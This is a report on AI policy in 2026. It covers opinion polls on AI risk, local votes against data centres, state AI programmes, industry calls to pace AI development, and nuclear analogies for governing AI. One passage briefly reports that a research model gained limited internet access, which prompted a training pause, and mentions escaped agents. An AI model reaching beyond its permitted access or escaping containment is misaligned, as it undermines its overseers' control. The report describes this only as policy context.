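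A long, persuasive event can have a larger effect than a headline, at least on people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who completed surveys before and after a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe loss of human power, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The talk had the most effect on newcomers to the subject. Of those who had known little about it, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and a fifth lowered it. The share who considered the risk a global priority was already 93 per cent before the talk and rose to 96 per cent. The study had no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had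 just heard.

Two other experiments measured support for regulation, which matters more for policy, and found that messages about AI could move it in either direction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites work by Heinrich and Witko (2024) in which a message about AI replacing workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI could help the environment, and those people became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI.

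### Other countries

In the seven-country survey, support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India. People can support regulation without fearing AI. In a KPMG survey cited by Lawfare, 69 per cent of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. The Chinese appear to like AI and still want it regulated, while many Americans who want regulation distrust the technology.

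Trust in the regulator might explain the Chinese answers. In an earlier KPMG study that Axios reported in 2023, 86 per cent of Chinese respondents were confident that their government could regulate AI, against 49 per cent in the United States, 47 per cent in Japan and 45 per cent in Britain. But 70 per cent of Indians were also confident, and India is near the bottom for wanting regulation.

Some polls have asked directly about slowing AI development. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov found that between 58 and 61 per cent of Americans supported a pause, depending on how it described the letter. The research group Rethink Priorities asked almost the same question, but said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter rather than more than 1,000, and found 51 per cent support. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*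 of students at elite Chinese universities found less support for a pause than either American poll.

These students will supply many of China's future engineers and officials, but they are a small and privileged group. Online panels used for wider surveys in China tend to include too many educated city-dwellers, and people may hesitate to criticise a technology that the government promotes. In addition, a Chinese respondent who wants AI regulated may be endorsing existing government policy, whereas an American who gives the same answer usually wants a change.

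## What public pressure and state programmes have changed in AI

Few Americans can influence how fast a company trains its next AI model, but in 2026 many objected to the data centres where companies do the training, and some could vote on them. The biggest new data centres, which are large buildings full of computers, need more than a gigawatt (GW) of electricity, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. While local people tried to stop these buildings, several governments were trying to speed AI up, and some industry leaders were asking for rules to slow it down.

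### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in 38 local jurisdictions across ten states decided at least 41 measures on data centres, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). Ohio had 21 of them. The industry's only clear win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected extra reviews for large industrial projects.

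Other trackers reached different totals because they included different measures and stopped counting at different times, but they agree that the side favouring restrictions won. The website Data Centers on the Ballot listed 45 measures, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 33 restrictions had passed by the next morning and six more were ahead. Rosebud Consulting later counted 44 approved restrictions (Fox 2 Detroit, *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). For the whole of 2026, Ballotpedia counted 46 wins for tighter limits out of 47 measures decided (Chen, *Election results 2026*, 2026).

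The ballot measures on data centres ranged from outright bans to advisory votes. Some limited energy use, and others required officials to get voters' approval before a project could go ahead. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counts only six or so places that voted for a ban, although its headline suggests that bans were the rule. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, about three-quarters of voters chose a ban. One Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

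Slade, Stockton and colleagues, writing for an outlet that opposes the industry, report in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson* that only about 266,000 people voted on these data centre measures, 77 per cent of them for restriction. Citizens, not officials, had initiated more than half of the measures, according to Capital B, so many of these communities already had organised opponents and were not typical. Even so, the result is the opposite of the 1976 state votes on nuclear power, which all went against restriction. Median support for restricting data centres was roughly 77 per cent both in counties that had voted for Donald Trump and in those that had voted for Kamala Harris, according to Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026).

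In a national NBC News exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23 per cent called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a major factor. The combined 56 per cent does not measure how many chose a candidate because of AI, because voters could call several issues major and the question covered both AI and data centres, according to The Free Press Journal. Scripps News reports in *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026) that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and the Associated Press reports in *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters.

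### Why people objected

The most common complaint was about electricity bills. US electricity prices have risen by roughly 10 per cent since early 2024, and many voters blame data centres, with some reason. A Cornell University study of four large power grids found that higher energy costs linked to data centres fell hardest on poorer, rural households in 2025, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

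Water was a bigger concern in dry places. Clayton Tucker, who won the election for Texas agriculture commissioner, said ranchers everywhere were worried about their water supply. People also complained about noise, lost farmland and how few permanent jobs a finished data centre provides. The software company Oracle promised 1,000 long-term jobs at a huge campus in Abilene, Texas, but the Texas Tribune put the number at about 100 (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

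People might make most of these complaints about any large factory. But in the CBS News exit poll, voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, said data centres stand for people's fear of losing their jobs to AI as well as for energy prices. A data centre is one of the few visible parts of the AI industry, and a county board can refuse it a permit. The exit poll cannot show whether opposition to data centres or dislike of AI came first, since someone angry about a noisy building may come to dislike AI too.

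### How politicians responded

Democrats who had promised to pause or restrict data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. The issue probably did not decide those races. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University whose institute had polled the state on data centres, warned that candidates' defeats are hard to attribute directly to data centres, because voters linked the centres to the general cost of living.

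Politicians who changed their minds are better evidence of public influence. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 he effectively froze new connections between data centres and the grid, and in September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this an "election year pause" and beat him by 57 per cent to 41. In Wisconsin, David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked that position, then supported one and won. In New Mexico, colleagues told State Representative Micaela Lara Cadena in July that her proposed moratorium was "dead on arrival". By December the governor-elect supported one, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

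Politicians both followed public opinion and spent heavily to stir it up. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on them by more than three to one. But residents had been fighting individual projects since at least 2023, before Democrats united around the issue about a year before the election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that well-funded groups in favour of AI struggled to turn their spending into victories.

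### What has become law

By early December 2026 the elections had changed few laws, because most of the winners would not take office until January. The main statewide restriction dated from 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered a one-year pause in state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to Linklaters (2026). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium in April, but the governor vetoed it to protect jobs at a project already under way (Reuters, *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill*, 2026).

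In Texas, the first result of the election was looser restrictions. The environmental regulator returned to normal permit reviews in mid-November, two weeks after Abbott's defeat and several weeks before the audit that was supposed to end the pause. The first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion project by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. The grid operator's freeze on large new connections remained, and Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium when she takes office on 19 January.

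The Texas city of Denton adopted a 90-day data center moratorium on 1 December. A New York bill with stricter rules was on its way to Governor Hochul (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*, 2026). New Mexico's legislators were discussing an 18-month pause. In Colorado, at least 18 cities and towns had already passed moratoriums, and legislators were preparing rival bills, one to stop the largest projects and another to attract them with tax breaks (Colorado Public Radio, *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers*, 2026).

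Almost all these measures are temporary, partly for legal reasons. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that courts would almost certainly strike down a permanent local ban, because it excludes a lawful use of land. If that is right, the outright bans that Ohio voters approved may not survive a challenge.

Electricity companies increasingly require data centres to commit to more than a decade of payments for power, whether or not they use it. This change has been less noticed but may last longer. From January, Virginia will require 14-year contracts and collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) finds that states with more than half of planned capacity already have such rules. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure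 its data centres need.

### How much construction the opposition has stopped

The most quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. The project's first two totals appear in WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025), the third in Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), and the fourth in Kahn's *Today's midterm elections have big implications for the future of AI* (2026).

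| Period | Projects that opponents blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 (6 blocked, 10 delayed) | $64 billion |
| March to June 2025 | 17 (8 blocked, 9 delayed) | $98 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | At least 45 | $68 billion |

These sums combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, which a company may still build or move to another town, so they are not losses. The researchers rely on public documents, including news reports and social media, so more press coverage will add cases to their count. Miquel Vila, who wrote the 2025 report, acknowledged that companies were proposing many more data centres, which would increase the number of disputes even if people's attitudes stayed the same. The total fell by almost half in the second quarter of 2026, although there is no sign that opposition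 was weakening.

US data-centre capacity under construction meanwhile rose by 48 per cent between December 2025 and June 2026, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, with a total capacity of 2.3 GW. That is hard to reconcile with the 45 projects Data Center Watch counted in a single quarter. The lower figure may include only projects delayed by a formal ban, not those stalled by lawsuits, hearings or nervous developers.

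Forecasts also vary widely. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) adds up planned capacity in nine states whose governors have imposed or promised a pause. *Data center diaspora* (Sunnucks) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate of how many planned data centres could be delayed by moratoriums. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports an estimate BloombergNEF made before the election of the effect of Abbott's pause.

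| What the estimate measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity in states whose governor backs a pause | 41% | Thomas |
| Planned data centres that moratoriums could delay | Up to 45% | Goldman Sachs |
| Planned capacity at risk from the Texas pause | 20% | BloombergNEF |
| Delay from a new Texas pause lasting until September 2027 | About 3 GW, or 2.5% of expected additions in 2027–30 | Rystad Energy |
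| Delay if pauses last another year | Over 10 GW, or about 8% | Rystad Energy |

The first three estimates include many projects that nobody would have built anyway. Companies have asked the Texas grid for 474 GW, more than five times the state's record peak demand, and the chair of the state's utility commission has said that much of this demand will never arrive. Rystad gives speculative projects little or no weight. It also notes that moratoriums rarely affect approved projects, and that about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. Slow construction will delay nearly a third of the capacity Rystad expects in those two years, far more than the pauses will.

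Rystad's estimate seems the most realistic, though it depends on regulators clearing the backlog within about two months of a pause. If they take six to eight months, a new Texas pause would delay about 7 GW instead of 3 GW.

Delay costs the most when a data centre is almost finished, as it does with nuclear reactors. Enverus estimates that a year's delay costs a developer less than $1 million per megawatt before construction, but between $8.4 million and $14.7 million once the computers have arrived. For a 100-megawatt site, that is under $100 million compared with roughly $1 billion. Moratoriums mostly stop projects before construction, when delay costs least. They may frighten investors, but they are unlikely to make AI computing unaffordable the way delays helped make reactors unaffordable.

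### Where the projects go instead

A data centre that one town refuses can often be built in another. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, told Kahn that if a community really does not want one, the company should "find another community". The analyst who writes Morning Energy expects developers to pursue more sites at once because each is now less likely to succeed, so opposition could increase the number of proposals.

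Some projects may leave the country. The day after the election, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. It must have planned the expansion long before the votes, so the election cannot have caused it, although local opposition over the previous year may have contributed. A consultant Sunnucks interviewed thought the election had only accelerated an existing shift.

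ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) predicts that most of the 70 GW of data centres under construction will go ahead, while large training clusters move to remote sites with their own power, to federal land, or to places such as Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. ABI has an interest in predicting upheaval because it sells advice to the industry's suppliers, but its reasoning about training is sound. Computers that answer users' requests work best near those users, whereas a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity. Local restrictions therefore displace training more easily than anything else AI companies do, and training is what people who fear losing control of AI most want to slow.

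Restrictions also change what companies build. About half of Texas's planned capacity will run at least partly on power generated on site, often from gas, which reduces the load on the grid but pollutes the air nearby. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been seeking small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their largest ones face delays. Sites of that size would fall below New York's 50-megawatt threshold.

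### National programmes to speed AI up

National governments were trying to accelerate AI while local governments were restricting buildings. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, used its first recommendation to ask Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, which it described as AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. The commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give the project priority for supplies.

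The commission proposed the programme out of fear of China, but its report contained little evidence that China had a similar one. The United States had made a similar mistake about Germany in 1944. Congress did not create the programme, and the AI companies raised the money themselves.

President Trump also compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, a comparison critics dispute. In an executive order signed on 24 November 2025, he directed the Energy Department to link its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in a single platform, train AI models for science on it, and connect them to robotic laboratories that could run experiments. The department had 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific problems and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. The aim was to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

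The Genesis order provided no money itself and made the work depend on funding from Congress. In December 2025 the Energy Department announced a first $320 million of investments. Technology companies were expected to spend more than 2,000 times as much on infrastructure in 2026, about $745 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The order let the department share data, sign agreements with companies and check who had access, but it did not let the department direct what the companies built. Genesis may well speed up science, but it accounts for only a small part of AI's acceleration.

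Trump has helped the companies more by removing obstacles. In July 2025 he ordered faster federal permits for data centres, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for them, including Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project once operated. These sites could take some of the projects that towns refuse. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But in the same order he told officials drafting a national law to leave most rules on data centres to the states, so the federal government did not try to override the local opposition that was about to grow.

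Besides warning of an advantage for China, Trump argues that slowing down would cost the country a great source of wealth. He called Abbott's first freeze a mistake and said data centres "could be bigger than oil", according to The Daily Signal's *Data Center Backlash Brings Thousands of Projects to a Screeching Halt*. He has said that communities that reject them will end up "backwards and poor". But he also made a concession on voters' most common complaint, persuading technology companies to pledge to pay for their own power.

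Some of his allies attribute the opposition to China. The Institute for Energy Research's *China, America's Chief Competitor in AI, Is Using Data Centers to Sow* cites an investigation by the social network X that found about 200 China-linked accounts posting on the subject. Such a campaign may well exist, but 200 accounts cannot explain why three-quarters of American voters do not want a data centre nearby.

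China's programme emphasises using AI more than reaching general intelligence first. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents in important fields by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The five-year plan China adopted in March 2026 extends AI to every sector of the economy. Such a policy commits local officials and state companies to the technology, and Chinese towns cannot vote on data centres.

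South Korea has mobilised more openly. President Lee Jae-myung wants the country to be one of the world's top three AI powers, and his government proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, triple the previous year's amount. In August 2025 it also chose five teams of companies to build a Korean rival to American and Chinese models. The teams compete for state-funded computing power, and some are eliminated at regular intervals. Only 16 per cent of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about AI in a 2025 Pew survey, the lowest share among the 25 countries covered. Lee therefore faces little of the resistance that Trump does, but there is no sign that voters were demanding the programme before he proposed it.

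### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

The strongest calls for a slowdown in 2026 came from the people building AI. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They wanted these tools so that development could be slowed later, and did not ask for an immediate halt.

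In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause.

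Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day, 30 November. They wanted companies to agree limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that companies could easily game this measure and that it did not capture much of what makes a model capable.

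David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was asking for rules that would protect it from competitors. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety made nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It also noted that in February 2026 the company had dropped its earlier commitments to pause on its own. Both criticisms concern Anthropic's motives, and neither shows that the proposed rules would be bad.

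The companies have also stopped some work themselves.

| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Unclear, possibly an incident |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An incident |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | The company's own judgement |

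OpenAI's September pause has the clearest cause. The company stopped work after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and did not resume until it had dealt with the problem. It has since disconnected its frontier training from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. The August pause came in the same summer as OpenAI's disclosure about its escaped agents, but the timing does not prove that one led to the other.

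Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what people intend). It is unclear from the timing whether the public influenced him. He announced the delay four weeks after the elections and eleven days after Anthropic first sold shares to the public, when the company had new reasons to care about its reputation. But he had called for a slowdown before the elections, and Axios reported on 24 November that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. These staff knew things about the models that voters did not. Insiders' judgement is therefore the best explanation for the delay, though public hostility may have made it easier to act on that judgement.

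These pauses have hardly changed the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, and nothing obliges its competitors to wait. A company that pauses alone also loses some of its lead, which is why Amodei and Altman both want rules that bind everyone.

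Release dates have moved more. Anthropic has held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. The US government has also intervened, although Trump opposes slowing AI development. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. Officials seem to have acted out of concern for national security. The public had not asked for the system, and the administration has refused to release information about how it works.

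However, holding back a release does not slow training. A company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so the public may see fewer new models while the strongest ones improve as fast as before.

### Whether the rules match the fears

Some defenders of the industry argue that the backlash will produce rules that do harm without making anyone safer. The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* (2026) warns that the United States could lose its lead unless politicians and companies win public support for data centres. People who worry about AI itself have a different reason to be disappointed, because New York's order does not require anyone to test a model. It applies to any data centre above 50 megawatts, whether it stores photographs or trains a model that could find flaws in a bank's software, and a company that trains such a model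 in Texas or Norway can still sell it in New York.

The rules are much better suited to the complaints about bills and water. If a data centre must pay for its own grid connection and sign a 14-year contract, other customers are less likely to bear the cost. Junie Joseph, who is drafting a moratorium bill in Colorado, said her concern was "not about the technology itself". A pause on new data centres gives officials time to write rules on who pays for future ones, though it does not reduce the bills people already pay.

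The measures therefore suit people who object to data-centre construction more than people who object to AI, though both groups voted for them. Politicians may also find it convenient to confuse the two objections, because a moratorium on construction is popular and easy to announce, and it leaves the AI companies' research alone. Lara Cadena similarly worries that New Mexico legislators who helped to attract a huge data-centre campus now support a moratorium in order to weaken the permanent rules that follow it.

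Restrictions on building data centres could still slow AI as a side effect, since the leading companies have less computing power than they want. But the restrictions would have to spread much further and last much longer to do so. If pauses continue for an extra year, Rystad expects the United States to have about 170 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW. It expects companies to make up most of that 4 per cent shortfall by the end of 2030.

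## How far the nuclear and Apollo cases carry over to AI

American officials who want faster progress in AI often compare it to the atomic bomb project. "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN," the Energy Department wrote on X, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* People who want AI to slow down also draw on nuclear history. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, while Sam Altman suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

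Some people use the nuclear comparison to argue for both restraint and competition. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), written by a former Pentagon nuclear planner, calls for licensing the most capable models and banning AI from authorising strategic attacks. It also argues that the United States should stay ahead, and opposes freezing development while China continues. Whether the nuclear and Apollo cases are any guide to AI depends on which of their features AI shares.

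### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then followed up the references. She included only works that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She left out works that did not examine nuclear history or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to AI weapons. These rules probably favoured writers who find the comparison useful, because they would have excluded a sceptic who dismissed it in a few pages and recommended nothing.

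Hatz sorted the works by the problem they address. The table gives one lesson from each group.

| Problem | Nuclear history used | A lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling a new technology early | 1938 to 1951 | Spies kept rivals close behind the Manhattan Project, so developers cannot count on a secret lead to give them time for safety work |
| Rivalry between states | Deterrence and arms races | Spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner |
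| International agreements | The IAEA and arms treaties | Inspectors may be able to verify an agreement if they concentrate on computer chips |
| Safety rules at home | Regulation of reactors | Developers should have to show that risks are below a set limit |

The review mainly concludes that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for describing rivalry. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could sabotage the other's AI facilities, deterring both from seeking dominance alone. Nuclear history also provides warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. Radical ideas for AI are easier to discuss because serious people once proposed something equally radical, handing atomic energy to an international body.

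Forecasting that AI will follow the path of nuclear weapons requires a close resemblance between the two, unlike these other uses of the comparison. The same causes have to be at work, and Hatz lists several differences that make this doubtful. AI is mostly software, it changes much faster, private companies lead its development, and inspectors would find it harder to monitor. There is also no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima.

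Researchers have also changed which period they compare with AI. Early studies mostly examined the 1940s, when a few scientists worried about a weapon that did not yet exist. More recent studies tend to draw on later treaties and regulators. Hatz suggests that AI may be developing too quickly for researchers to settle on the right period.

### The case for the comparison

Supporters of the nuclear comparison point first to the scale of the danger. Chakravorti (2026), writing in Foreign Policy, argues that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than to electrification or the Industrial Revolution, because it carries similar systemic risks and existing institutions are just as inadequate. Many AI researchers agree about the scale of the danger, and in 2023 hundreds of them signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

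The rivalry between governments over AI is also similar to the one over nuclear weapons. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*, China reacted to recent American calls for a slowdown much as the Soviet Union reacted to the Baruch Plan. In both cases, the country that was behind suspected the leading country of trying to preserve its advantage.

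Some of the earliest warnings about both nuclear weapons and AI came from people who were building the technology, a parallel that Common Dreams calls striking. Dario Amodei has compared himself to Leo Szilard and recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his staff, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, the Russian text of an American essay from September 2026. Unlike Szilard, however, Amodei runs a company that sells the technology he warns about.

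Later nuclear experts had more mixed motives than Szilard. *Strange Stability* (2026) discusses a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard. Wilson describes Cold War experts who advised the government, spoke publicly for arms control and worked privately for weapons-makers. They supported "development without deployment", which allowed research on new weapons to continue. AI companies do something similar when they hold back a model's release but keep using it for research, although this resembles the 1960s much more closely than the Manhattan Project.

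Finally, nuclear weapons and advanced AI both need large facilities. The Manhattan Project could not hide its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford from everyone, and AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* argues that a rival would notice the electricity consumption of a secret superintelligence project. If so, governments could check whether others were keeping an agreement. But a reader commenting on *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper about the same kind of race, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained strong models with limited hardware. The reader suggests that a few hundred excellent researchers and a few thousand chips might be enough, and would be much easier to hide.

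### Where the Manhattan Project misleads

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. She notes that analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, but the nuclear comparison seems to have become the dominant one. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Gibbons thinks this framing has had too little scrutiny, as have comparisons of nuclear and AI safety and of who controls each technology. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, while people who invoke the Manhattan Project usually want nearly the opposite.

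Gibbons accepts part of the nuclear comparison. She finds it helpful to compare an American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's agreement, with a company head who decides to release a dangerous model. But a nuclear weapon kills people directly, while a released model does most of its damage later, when some of its many users put it to malicious use.

Ownership is the most obvious difference between the Manhattan Project and AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" because the US government started the bomb project, ran it and then controlled the technology. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, the economic historian Adam Tooze objects to the Trump administration comparing its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. He points out that the main figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest.

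The contrast is weaker for the later arms race. Tooze cites a Brookings Institution estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed. But they depended on government orders, whereas AI companies can also raise money from investors and sell to the public.

The Manhattan Project had a single goal. Lawfare contrasts it with Apollo, a public, civilian programme whose guidance and propulsion technology had many other uses, and argues that the United States needs to lead in many applications of AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to nuclear models of regulation because AI is a general-purpose technology, so a rule that keeps it away from most countries would deny them ordinary tools as well as weapons.

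Even people who want to win an AI race with China may learn the wrong lesson from the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) attributes the project's success to talent and steady research funding, and argues that China is now better at providing both. A politician who remembers only that the bomb was built in three years might fund a crash programme and cut funding for the universities that train its scientists.

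Those who want an international agency for AI may overestimate what the nuclear one achieved. Minval Politika points out that South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, that Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. Inspections and treaties helped, but a superpower's threats and guarantees often mattered more. LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* that governing AI at home is more urgent than building an international system.

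### A forecast from 2020

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked how anyone could tell when artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "a Manhattan Project away". In 1932 no amount of money would have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know what to build. By 1942 they had divided the problem into parts, such as enriching uranium and designing explosive lenses, that separate teams could work on at once. Levin and Maas call the extent to which a problem can be divided this way its "surface area". Once it is large enough, a field is on a "runway", and a huge project can finish the job within a few years.

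They listed six signs that AI was approaching that point:

- Researchers have a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of computing power, data or money will buy.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare theoretical insights.
- Several approaches are available, so that one failure does not stop the work.
- Experiments give quick results.
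- Companies or governments suddenly behave as if they know something, for instance by seeking far more money.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought AI had probably not reached the runway, partly because no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each used about 0.4 per cent of US economic output at their peak, equivalent to roughly $80 billion a year in 2020. Levin and Maas thought only a few rich states could attempt an AGI project on that scale, because it was effectively beyond private means.

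By 2026 technology companies expected to spend about $745 billion on infrastructure in a year, more than nine times that figure. Not all of it was for AGI, but the companies were clearly acting as if money could buy progress. This suggests that AI is on the runway, or at least that the people paying for it think so. Levin and Maas chose the right sign to watch but misjudged who would pay, having based their sense of scale on two government programmes that had no product to sell.

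They also predicted that governments would change their behaviour abruptly. As long as a government believes nobody can sprint to AGI, it gives up little by cooperating. Once it believes it could, it will reason that its rival could too, and may start sprinting at once even if it is unsure. This has happened only in part. A congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024, but Congress did not create one, perhaps because private companies were already racing to develop AI without one.

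### Five technologies compared

The table compares AI with four older technologies on features that seem to have affected public reactions. Some entries are matters of judgement, especially in the last row.

| | Atomic weapons | Nuclear power | Apollo | Genetically modified crops | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | States | States and electricity companies | US government | Seed companies and farmers | Mostly private companies |
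| Who profits | Military contractors | Plant owners and builders | Contractors | Seed companies and farmers | AI and chip companies, their investors and some users |
| Daily users | None | Hundreds of millions, mostly without choosing it | None | Many, mostly through animal feed | Hundreds of millions, mostly by choice |
| Is harm visible and local? | From tests and bases, but not from arsenals | Near plants, and after accidents | Hardly any harm | Mostly not visible | From data centres, but rarely from models |
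| Is a rival named? | Germany, then the Soviet Union | Rarely | Soviet Union | Rarely | China |
| Can opponents block one site? | Sometimes | Yes | Nobody seriously tried | Yes, but shops and regulators mattered more | Data centres, yes |
| Could one failure be global? | Yes, through war | No, though fallout can cross borders | No | Very unlikely | Possibly, but experts disagree |
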